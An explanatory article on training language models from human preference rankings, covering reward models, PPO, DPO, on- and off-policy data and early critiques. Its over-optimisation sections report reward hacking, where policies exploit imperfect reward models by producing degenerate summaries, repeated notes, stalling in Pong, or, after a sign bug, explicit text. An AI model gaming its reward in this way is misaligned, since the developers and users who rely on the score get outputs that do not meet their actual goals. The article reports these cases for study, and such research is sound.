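# Learning from preference rankings with and without a separate reward model

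## The question and the ideas it rests on

Learning from preference rankings improves a language model by using people's judgements about which of its answers are better. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and so can write text, one piece at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then adjust it to answer questions usefully. Rankings are used at this later stage. From 2017 to 2022, the standard method was to train a second network, the reward model, to predict people's choices, and then to adjust the language model until the reward model gave its answers high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Critics asked whether the second network was necessary, since a ranking can be written down and a language model already learns from written text.

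In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert uses the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence." One answer correctly describes Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter the short blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the long ones. The other vaguely mentions light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". An annotator, the person comparing the answers, picks the Rayleigh answer. The problem is how the training program should use the prompt, the two answers and this one preference to change the language model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes.

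Developers ask annotators to choose between answers because, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of the same course, people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. Few annotators would write a good short poem about an optimistic goldfish, but most can pick the better of two. A comparison differs from a rating, which scores one answer by itself, say 4 out of 5. Annotators often record how strongly they prefer an answer (Anthropic used an eight-point scale for early versions of its model Claude), but almost all developers reduce this to a chosen answer and a rejected one before training.

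### Next-token prediction and its limits

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Next-token prediction trains it to give high probability to each next token of a given text. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns. Suppose an answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Their losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, about 2.41 in all. That total is also minus the logarithm of 0.09, the probability of the three tokens together, so reducing the loss token by token makes the whole answer more probable.

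Pretraining applies this loss to a very large amount of text, often 5 to 50 trillion tokens according to Lambert, in *Lecture 1*. The resulting model continues documents. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Supervised fine-tuning is the usual way to correct this. It trains the model further on chosen example answers with the same next-token loss, but the program normally counts only the answer's tokens, not the prompt's. It also uses smaller batches of text and makes much smaller adjustments at each step. After fine-tuning and further training, the model Tülu 3 405B responded to the same words with a plain statement about Bush and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

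Supervised fine-tuning can make some use of the sky comparison by training on the Rayleigh answer and discarding the other, but this wastes half the evidence. Adding the rejected answer to the training text unchanged would be worse, because the next-token loss makes all training text more probable and has no term for text that the model should write less often. A method that learns from the vague answer must therefore either change the loss or mark the answer as worse in the training text. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) calls a training signal that lowers the probability of particular answers a "negative gradient" and sorts methods by whether they have one.

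Work on preferences also brought in vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that selects actions. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers treat the network as a probability distribution over human writing during pretraining, then as a policy whose outputs earn a reward during preference training. "Policy" here always means the language model in training. Its action can be the next token or, as in most preference methods, the complete answer.

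### From choices to scores

Most methods that change the loss start from a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives every item a positive strength $p$ and assumes that a judge prefers item A to item B with probability $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where the score $r$ can be any number, turns this into

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

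The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both does not change the prediction. If the Rayleigh answer scores 1 point more than the vague one, the model predicts that an annotator will choose it 73% of the time.

Training then adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices probable. The loss for one comparison is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. With no gap between the scores, the prediction is an even chance and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.31 for a gap of 1 and 0.05 for a gap of 3, but rises to 1.31 when the rejected response scores 1 higher, so scores that contradict the annotators receive the strongest correction. Although this step is part of a pipeline named after reinforcement learning, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) observes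 that fitting a reward model is standard logistic regression, the textbook method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome.

Longer rankings fit the same scheme. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a program can train on all of them. Or it can use the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of all four answers, then the best of the remaining three, and so on. With two answers, Plackett–Luce reduces to Bradley–Terry.

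The assumption behind the formula is convenient but often false. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Swamy and colleagues add that the model is not reasonable for choices pooled from many raters, as in large datasets. If half the annotators always prefer the short answer and half always prefer the long one, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is zero, the same as if every annotator were indifferent. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation, and it remains the usual starting point because nothing else is as simple.

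The formula does not specify what computes the scores. A separate network can do it, but a policy already assigns a number to every answer, the logarithm of the answer's probability. Dumoulin and colleagues show that one can substitute this number for $r$ and fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a reward model.

### One comparison in four forms

The annotator's choice about the sky can therefore reach a training program in quite different shapes:

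- **A pair for a reward model.** The program gives both answers to a separate network and adjusts that network until the Rayleigh answer gets the higher score.
- **A pair for a direct loss on the policy.** The program raises the probability of the Rayleigh answer relative to that of the vague one inside the language model itself, as in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method of 2023.
- **A ranked list written as text.** The prompt, the better answer under the words "best answer" and the other under "second-best answer" form one document, which the policy learns to predict token by token.
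- **An answer with a quality label.** Each answer becomes a training text of its own with a word such as "good" or "bad" beside it, and users later prompt the model with "good".

Neither the ranked document nor the quality label needs the Bradley–Terry formula, because the text itself includes the judgement. The two can also be combined, as in Chain of Hindsight, a method Dumoulin and colleagues describe. A training sequence contains both answers, each after a phrase that marks it as desirable or undesirable. When someone uses the model, the prompt includes the phrase for desirable answers.

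### Where the answers come from

Where the two answers come from matters as much as the loss. Offline data is a fixed set of answers and judgements that developers collected before training. On-policy data consists of fresh answers from the current policy. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) defines this contrast formally. In its offline setting, the starting policy writes all the answers, so what the program learns doesn't affect them. In its online setting, the policy that writes the answers in round $t$ already reflects the judgements from the previous $t-1$ rounds.

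Offline data is cheaper to collect because people can make all the comparisons at once, but its answers don't match what the policy writes during training. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish two sources of this mismatch in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. If another model wrote the answers, the policy differs from that model before training begins. Every update then moves the policy further from the answers in the data. An annotator's judgment of the vague sky answer is of little use to a policy that would never write anything so vague.

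Standard RLHF is on-policy in that the policy writes new answers throughout training and the reward model scores them immediately, but it is offline in that the human comparisons used to train the reward model are usually old. Guo and colleagues note that the reward model then has to score kinds of answers it never received feedback on. Writers also use these terms loosely. *Humanline* (2025) uses "online" as shorthand for training that is both online and on-policy. Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the makers of Tülu 3 wanted "on-policy" comparisons, meaning that some of the answers came from the model they were tuning, within a larger pool from other models.

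The simplest way to use fresh answers is best-of-N, which draws N answers to a prompt and keeps the one that a judge scores highest, without changing the policy's parameters. The judge is often a reward model, but it can also be a second language model instructed to compare answers. If developers then fine-tune the policy on the winning answers, the procedure is called rejection sampling, which typically uses 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt.

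### Three separate questions

People who argue about whether RLHF needs a reward model tend to conflate three questions: whether a separate network must judge the answers, whether the policy must train on its own samples, and whether the training loss is plain next-token prediction.

Whether training needs a reward model and whether it needs reinforcement learning are separate questions, as rejection sampling shows. In this method, a separate reward model judges answers the policy wrote, and the policy trains on the selected ones with the same loss as supervised fine-tuning. Rejection sampling therefore supports both the view that next-token prediction can replace reinforcement learning and the view that a reward model is indispensable. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers from an old dataset uses the same loss but needs neither a reward model nor fresh samples. The table compares these with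 other methods, including Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm used in most early RLHF.

| Method | Separate network judges? | Policy trains on its own samples? | Plain next-token loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, then PPO | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rejection sampling | Yes | Yes, in batches | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on chosen answers from a fixed dataset | No | No | Yes |
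| Human quality labels on a fixed dataset | No | No | Yes |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | No | No | No |
| DPO on fresh answers, with a second language model choosing | Yes | Yes | No |
| DPO on fresh answers, with the policy itself choosing | No | Yes | No |

Guo and colleagues proposed a form of DPO in which a second language model chooses the better response in each pair. They list the method as needing no reward model, and it doesn't involve training one. But in their experiments, a large version of Google's PaLM 2 made these choices for a much smaller version, so a separate network still judged the responses.

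The word "likelihood" is also confusing when applied to the loss. DPO and next-token prediction both maximise a likelihood computed from the policy's token probabilities, but next-token prediction maximises the likelihood of a text, while DPO maximises the likelihood of the annotators' choices between texts. DPO can do this by making the rejected answer less probable. Swamy and colleagues accordingly describe DPO as a classification problem over whole answers.

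In practice, the choice of judge and the choice of samples are hard to separate. New answers have no human verdict, and people cannot compare millions of them while training runs, so on-policy methods mostly use a network to judge them. Comparing PPO with DPO on a fixed dataset therefore changes the judge, the samples and the loss at once, and a difference in results cannot be attributed to any one of them. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, removed one of these differences by using the same loss in both arms. One arm drew its answers from a fixed dataset and the other from the current policy, with a model trained on the same comparisons choosing the preferred answers.

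That shared starting point makes the dispute more than a matter of engineering taste. Swamy and colleagues invoke the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that processing data cannot add information about its source. A reward model is a processed form of the comparisons, so it can contain no more information than they do, and the policy's own samples carry no new information about what people want. By this reasoning, training a separate reward model is an unnecessary step. Yet when Swamy and colleagues surveyed the most capable models in early 2025, they found that the developers had almost always trained one.

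## A reward model trained on comparisons, then PPO (2017 to 2020)

Reward models were first trained to reduce the cost of human feedback. A reinforcement learning program needs a score for everything it tries, often over hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to watch all of it would be too expensive. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people judge a small sample of a program's behaviour, trained a network to predict those judgements, and used its predictions to score the rest. The network adds no information about what people want beyond the judgements it was trained on.

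In these first experiments, the programs controlled eight simulated robots and played seven Atari video games rather than producing language. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to pick the better one. The reward model was a Bradley–Terry model in which a clip's score is the sum of the rewards predicted for its individual moments. With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but on Qbert it never got past the first level. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward formula, using 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

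Christiano and colleagues estimated that the separate reward model cut the human feedback needed by about three orders of magnitude. An Atari run then took roughly $25 of computing and $36 of labour at the US minimum wage, so reducing labour further would have gained little. They used A2C and TRPO, two reinforcement learning algorithms older than PPO, which was not yet part of the method.

### Two experiments with language

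Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. Annotators picked the best of four answers, which is the first choice in a Plackett–Luce ranking. In the style tasks, the policy continued a passage from a book in either a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. After 5,000 comparisons per task, annotators preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Collecting 20,000 comparisons instead made almost no difference.

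Summarisation went less well. With 60,000 comparisons, the policy mostly learned to copy. 71% of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts came straight from the post, and 98% of those in its news summaries came from the article. Annotators still preferred these summaries to human-written ones, 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even better. The researchers had asked them to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and a copied sentence is quick to check. Copying did make the summaries more accurate. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model with supervised fine-tuning alone. The copying came from the annotators' judgements, so a method without a reward model would probably have learned it too.

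In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues put much of their effort into working with the annotators. They trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and checked the annotators' choices against their own. They collected 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries and trained policies with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. People preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The larger policy did better still, but its summaries were longer, and length explained about a third of its lead over supervised fine-tuning. After a correction for length, people still preferred its summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

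This was the strongest early evidence for RLHF. It showed that comparisons were useful, but not that a reward model was the best way to use them, because Stiennon and colleagues did not train a policy on the comparisons without one. Their supervised models had learned from summaries that Reddit users happened to write. The researchers wanted to compare their method with fine-tuning on good summaries that took the same amount of labour to produce, but decided they could not afford to.

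The gap between human judgements and training samples was large in every case:

| Experiment | Policy | Human comparisons | Samples used to train the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | Small game-playing network | 5,500 per game | 50 million time steps |
| Ziegler and colleagues, style | 774 million parameters | 5,000 per task | 2 million answers |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 774 million parameters | 60,000 per task | 2 million answers |
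| Stiennon and colleagues | 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters | 64,832 | 1 million answers |

### One training step

By 2020 the method had settled into the form later known as standard RLHF. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers and keep a frozen copy of it as the reference model. They make the reward model from another copy by replacing its output layer with one that gives a single number, then train it on the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. They then train the policy by repeating the following loop many thousands of times.

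1. The policy writes an answer to each of a batch of prompts. Stiennon and colleagues used 512 prompts at a time for their smaller model.
2. The reward model reads each finished answer and gives it a score $r(x,y)$.
3. The program subtracts the KL penalty, which depends on how much more probable the answer has become than it was under the reference model. With $h_\theta(y)$ for the natural log of the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, what remains is

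$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,h_\theta(y)$$

4. PPO adjusts the policy so that answers with a high $R$ become more probable and answers with a low $R$ less so.

Suppose the reward model gives a summary 2.0 points, and the policy assigns that summary $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times the probability that the reference model does. The penalty is $\beta$ times the natural log of that ratio. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value in Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which leaves 1.5 points. The average of this log-ratio over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, expressed here in nats.

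The fourth step needs another network. The score arrives only when the answer is complete, so a value network, also known as a critic, estimates at each token what the final score will be. The difference between the outcome and this estimate is the advantage, $\hat A$. If the value network expected 1.2 and the summary earned 1.5, the advantage is roughly 0.3, and the update makes the summary's tokens more likely. PPO also limits the size of each change. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) proposes maximising

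$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

where "clip" replaces values outside the stated range with the nearest end of it. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the program gains nothing by raising the probability of a good token more than 20% above its value at sampling time. This restrains each update relative to the policy of a moment earlier. The KL penalty restrains the total drift from the reference model.

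The loop therefore needs four networks in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. Only the policy and the value network change, as *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) notes. Stiennon and colleagues made all four the same size, so training a policy of 6.7 billion parameters meant holding about 27 billion parameters in memory, and the reinforcement learning alone took about 320 GPU-days. The method was also sensitive to implementation details. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), an open reproduction of the summarisation work, lists more than 20 that matter, and developers still differ on basic ones. Stiennon and colleagues started the value network from the reward model, while Lambert reports that others start it from the fine-tuned language model with a new output layer.

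Ziegler and colleagues tried to make the reward model and the policy share parameters, which would have saved computation and might have kept the reward model as capable as the policy it scored. They gave up after several attempts. The policy trained on 2 million samples and the reward model on at most 60,000, so keeping the shared network good at both tasks meant repeating the comparisons until it overfitted them. Stiennon and colleagues got better results when the value network no longer shared parameters with the policy. These engineering failures in particular systems help explain why the separate network became standard, but they don't prove that a policy cannot learn from comparisons directly.

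### The objective and its exact solution

Over all prompts and answers, the loop tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This problem has an exact solution, which Ziegler and colleagues had already written down in 2019:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof line by line. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into $J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

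For example, a prompt might have only three possible answers. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. At $\beta = 1$ the weights are 0.6 × 1, 0.3 × 2.72 and 0.1 × 7.39, which come to 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.15, gives the new probabilities.

| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Solution at β = 1 | Solution at β = 0.5 |
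|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

At $\beta = 1$, the answer with the highest reward, C, is still not the most probable, because the reference model gave it a low probability. Always giving C would yield a reward of 2 minus a penalty of log 10, about 2.3, for a total of −0.3. The exact solution totals 0.77, and the unchanged reference model totals 0.5. Halving $\beta$ halves the weight of the penalty and moves most of the probability to C.

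Nobody can compute $Z$ for real text, because it sums over every possible answer. PPO instead approaches the solution by trial and error. Ziegler and colleagues checked how close PPO came to the ideal policy in a test where they knew the reward. They estimated the ideal policy by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them. After 2 million samples, PPO was still well short of the ideal, though longer training closed most of the gap. Their estimate worked only for policies fairly near the reference model, because a distant policy gives high probability to answers that the reference model almost never generates.

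*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula as a Bayesian update. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. Under this interpretation, the KL penalty is part of the goal. In the style tasks of the early experiments, annotators judged only style, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent. Without it, GPT-2 produced strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily". A bug once reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty in a way that still kept the policy close to natural language. Annotators had given sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned overnight to write fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt.

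### Whether the comparisons must be fresh

Researchers disagreed early on about whether people had to keep comparing outputs as the policy changed. Christiano and colleagues thought this was necessary. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, their Pong-playing policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the policy had moved into situations that no one had judged.

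Ziegler and colleagues found that, for style, comparisons of the original model's answers worked as well as a continuous supply of new ones. For summaries, annotators preferred the policy trained with continuous collection on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles (the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit). The size of this advantage is uncertain because training runs varied a good deal and repeating them with human annotators was expensive. With continuous collection, a fault in any part also stopped the whole system, and by the time the researchers identified a careless annotator, the bad judgements had often already gone into the reward model. They partly blamed continuous collection for their failure to notice the preference for copied sentences.

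They proposed collecting comparisons in batches. Stiennon and colleagues did this by repeatedly sending a large batch to annotators and retraining on everything collected so far. They called this "offline", but the batches included summaries from newer policies, so it falls between a fixed dataset and continuous collection.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when training optimises a policy so heavily for an imperfect score that the true quality of its answers falls. Stiennon and colleagues measured it by training a series of policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and asking people to judge the summaries. As the penalty weakened, the summaries first improved, then got worse while the predicted quality kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

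The most heavily optimised summaries are strange. The summary of a post by a 28-year-old Reddit user who wanted to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". In another, a landlord who had not repaired a user's fridge is "stubbornly" postponing the repair "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Almost every sample follows this template and ends with a plea such as "pls halp". The reward model gave this text high scores, although no annotator would have. It also had smaller faults in ordinary use. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher less than two-thirds of the time, while human judges preferred it about three-quarters of the time.

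Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, mapped the effect with a substitute for human judges. They treated a reward model of 6 billion parameters, taken from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, as the truth and called it the gold model. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$ as the distance travelled, two simple curves fitted the results:

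$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a' - b' \log d)$$

In both formulas, $a$ or $a'$ sets the early gains and $b$ or $b'$ the later losses. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and the PPO curve at $d = e^{a'/b' - 1}$. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N curve to data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt and used it to accurately predict the results for 60,000.

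Bigger proxies had smaller $b$ coefficients, so policies could move further from their starting point before quality fell. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies did little better than chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance. It only stopped the policy sooner, much like ending the run early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this could depend on their settings. They attributed most of the eventual decline to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy keeps rewarding length after it stops being useful. Because the gold model stood in for people, the experiment could not capture any difference between annotators' choices and what they want.

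### What later work found

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes this rise and fall as consistent across training methods and model sizes, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds it even without a separate reward model.

Fresh comparisons reduce over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues had calculated that splitting a run into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, should raise the final score by $b' d \log k$ if the coefficients stayed constant. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), using a policy with 410 million parameters and a gold model with 7 billion. The reward models became more robust each round, and training them on the combined comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. For most methods the gains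 shrank after the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. These results support the argument for continuing to collect comparisons, at least for small models with simulated judges.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given number of comparisons can take a policy. For $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, they found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

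$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. It implies very slow returns to data. Where the number of comparisons is the limiting factor, raising it from 10,000 to 100,000 increases the gain by only about 12%. The formula also implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Exceeding that budget risks over-optimisation, and a smaller budget wastes data.

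The upper limit in their proof applies to any use of the comparisons, with or without a reward model. But the proof assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, so that judging one answer reveals nothing about another, and that developers choose the pairs before seeing any judgements. It therefore doesn't limit what people could add by comparing new answers as the policy improves.

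## First doubts, and a proposal to write rankings as text (2020 to 2021)

Stiennon and colleagues released their summarisation paper on 2 September 2020. Five days later, a user of LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, linked to it in a post titled *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020). In the comments, the safety researcher Rohin Shah stressed how much the quality of the comparisons mattered. Another commenter, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, ran a text-generating bot and had trained a model to predict a kind of human preference for the bot's outputs. The blogger doubted that the paper's method needed all its parts, and later expanded the comment into an essay.

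### Two ideas joined by a reward model

nostalgebraist argued that OpenAI had combined two almost unrelated ideas. One is to collect comparisons and use them in some way to improve a model's answers. The other is to use reinforcement learning to maximise a score that applies only to complete answers. The reward model connects them. Training it is ordinary supervised learning, and PPO would work the same way on a score that had nothing to do with people, such as a count of commas. Good results from the whole pipeline therefore don't reveal how much each half contributed.

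Stiennon and colleagues had given three reasons for going beyond next-token prediction. Training this way doesn't distinguish a made-up fact from a harmless choice of synonym, it teaches a model to imitate bad examples along with good ones, and the text a model generates and then continues can differ from its training data. nostalgebraist accepted these faults but didn't see why they called for reinforcement learning. nostalgebraist argued that bad data harms a reward model too, that any method that trains on the model's own samples can address the mismatch, and that GPT-2 and GPT-3 wrote strikingly good text after next-token training alone. The last argument is weaker than the others, because a model can write fluently without writing what annotators prefer.

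nostalgebraist also suspected that the evaluation favoured OpenAI's policy. The people judging the final summaries seemed to be the same people who had supplied the comparisons. A model tuned to someone's taste should please that person more than a model that never saw it. A fairer test would have given a supervised model the same annotations in some form.

### Marking single tokens

Many faults occur at one identifiable point. If a model writes "Paris, the capital of Canada", the annotator wants "Canada" to be less probable there and may have no complaint about the rest. Rejecting the whole answer hides this information, and the reward model and PPO then have to work out which word was to blame. nostalgebraist suggested letting annotators select the bad tokens themselves. Training could then raise the probability of the good tokens, $G$, and lower that of the bad ones, $B$:

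$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t\in G}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) + \sum_{t\in B}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The first sum is the usual next-token loss. The second has no lower limit, because the logarithm of a probability goes to negative infinity as the probability approaches zero, so training could keep pushing down a token that the model already never writes. nostalgebraist expected related losses to behave better. One candidate is unlikelihood training, which uses $-\log(1-p)$ for a bad token with probability $p$. This loss is 0.69 at $p=0.5$ and only 0.01 at $p=0.01$, so it has little effect once the token is rare.

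A reader replied that the proposal still needed a way to turn people's preferences about tokens into numbers for training. The reader thought it looked like OpenAI's method with a horizon of one, meaning that each token gets its own reward and training does not have to divide credit across a whole answer. nostalgebraist largely agreed that the two were similar, but wanted a fixed rule instead of a learned reward model, and a reward at every token. Only setting the horizon to one in OpenAI's system would give the entire score to the last token, so the policy would behave like the original model until then.

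The proposal works better for an error in a specific token, such as a wrong capital city, than for an omission, such as a summary that leaves out the main event, because an omission has no bad token to select. nostalgebraist acknowledged that OpenAI's approach made most sense if people couldn't judge quality token by token. Another limitation is that a fixed rule applies only to text that people have marked, whereas a reward model can score new text, though not always correctly.

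Later researchers kept the token-level signal but obtained it from a network. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, started from rankings of whole answers and trained a reward model to give every token a score $r_t$ between 0 and 1. They combined the token scores into a score for the answer, then fitted these totals to the rankings with the Plackett–Luce model. Simply adding up the scores would favour long answers. Twenty tokens at 0.3 total 6, while ten better tokens at 0.5 total only 5, so one of their alternatives uses the average. Where they had example answers to learn from, they trained the policy with a weighted next-token loss:

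$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t w_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}), \qquad w_t = \frac{r_t}{\sum_{k} r_k}$$

The weights are never negative, so this loss can give a bad token zero weight but cannot lower its probability. When they had no example answers, they used reinforcement learning with a reward at each token.

In a January 2025 update, Yang and colleagues reported results for PPO on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, with GPT-4o as the judge. With token-level rewards, the model scored 49.3 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, compared with 36.6 with one reward per answer. On MT-Bench, another benchmark, the scores were closer, at 7.93 and 7.76. In follow-up work, they found that single tokens were too fine a unit and proposed rewarding complete segments of text. These results support nostalgebraist's view that a single verdict on a whole answer is a coarse signal, but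 they come from a system with a separate reward model and reinforcement learning.

### An attempt at music

The writer Gwern Branwen had already tried OpenAI's method at home, on two consumer graphics cards, between November 2019 and January 2020. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes the experiment, which began with a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on folk tunes in ABC notation, a way of writing music as letters and numbers. In each round, Branwen listened to about ten seconds of each tune in pairs of generated tunes and chose the better one, then retrained the reward model on all the ratings so far and ran PPO against it to produce new tunes to rate. About 23 rounds took more than 40 hours of listening and produced 7,429 ratings, a slight overcount because Branwen recorded each tie as two opposite ratings.

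The policy collapsed repeatedly. After several thousand steps it would settle on a pattern that the reward model scored highly, usually one note or phrase repeated to the end of the tune, and produce little else. Branwen rated these tunes down and added automatic losses for known bad patterns, but the next run settled on another pattern. With a stronger KL penalty, the policy stayed steady for a long time but still collapsed suddenly. OpenAI's code also gave a fixed reward of −1 to any sample without a full stop near its beginning. This rule made sense for English prose, but ABC tunes rarely contain full stops, so every tune got −1 until Branwen found and removed the rule.

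For the final test, Branwen stopped the last run before it collapsed and compared its tunes blind with those of the original model. The tunes from reinforcement learning won 93 of 210 comparisons, about 44%. Chance could explain a result this close to even, but it showed no sign of the large gains OpenAI had reported. By contrast, cleaning up the formatting of the training tunes had improved the music immediately.

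The failure is weak evidence against using two models. Branwen suspected that there were too few ratings, since OpenAI had used about eight times as many for each summarisation task in 2019. The pairs were also less informative, because OpenAI's annotators compared continuations of the same passage, while Branwen compared unrelated tunes, which differ in so many ways that one choice reveals little about why the winner was better. The automatic ratings, which brought the total to 25,508, may also have trained the reward model to detect broken notation rather than musical quality. After the 2020 summarisation results, Branwen added in the LessWrong discussion that larger reward models probably need fewer examples to learn subtle preferences.

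Branwen first proposed keeping the reward model and dropping PPO. A reward model is a neural network, so a program can calculate how a small change to its input would alter the score. The program could start with a random tune, represent it as a list of numbers and adjust them step by step to raise the score. Starting from many tunes at once should expose many faults in the reward model, whereas each PPO run took a day or more and typically exposed one. If this search was too slow for everyday use, a language model could learn the improved tunes by next-token prediction. However, the adjusted numbers might no longer correspond to any readable text.

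Branwen also considered a method with no reward model. Language models already responded to labels, such as an author's name or a genre, that were placed before a text in training and again in the prompt. Branwen asked whether a model trained on rated text would write better when prompted with "5 stars", and answered "Probably not", reasoning that goodness is much subtler than genre. The passage is undated, but it introduces the music experiment, so it probably predates Branwen's change of approach in 2021.

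### Giving the reward as an input

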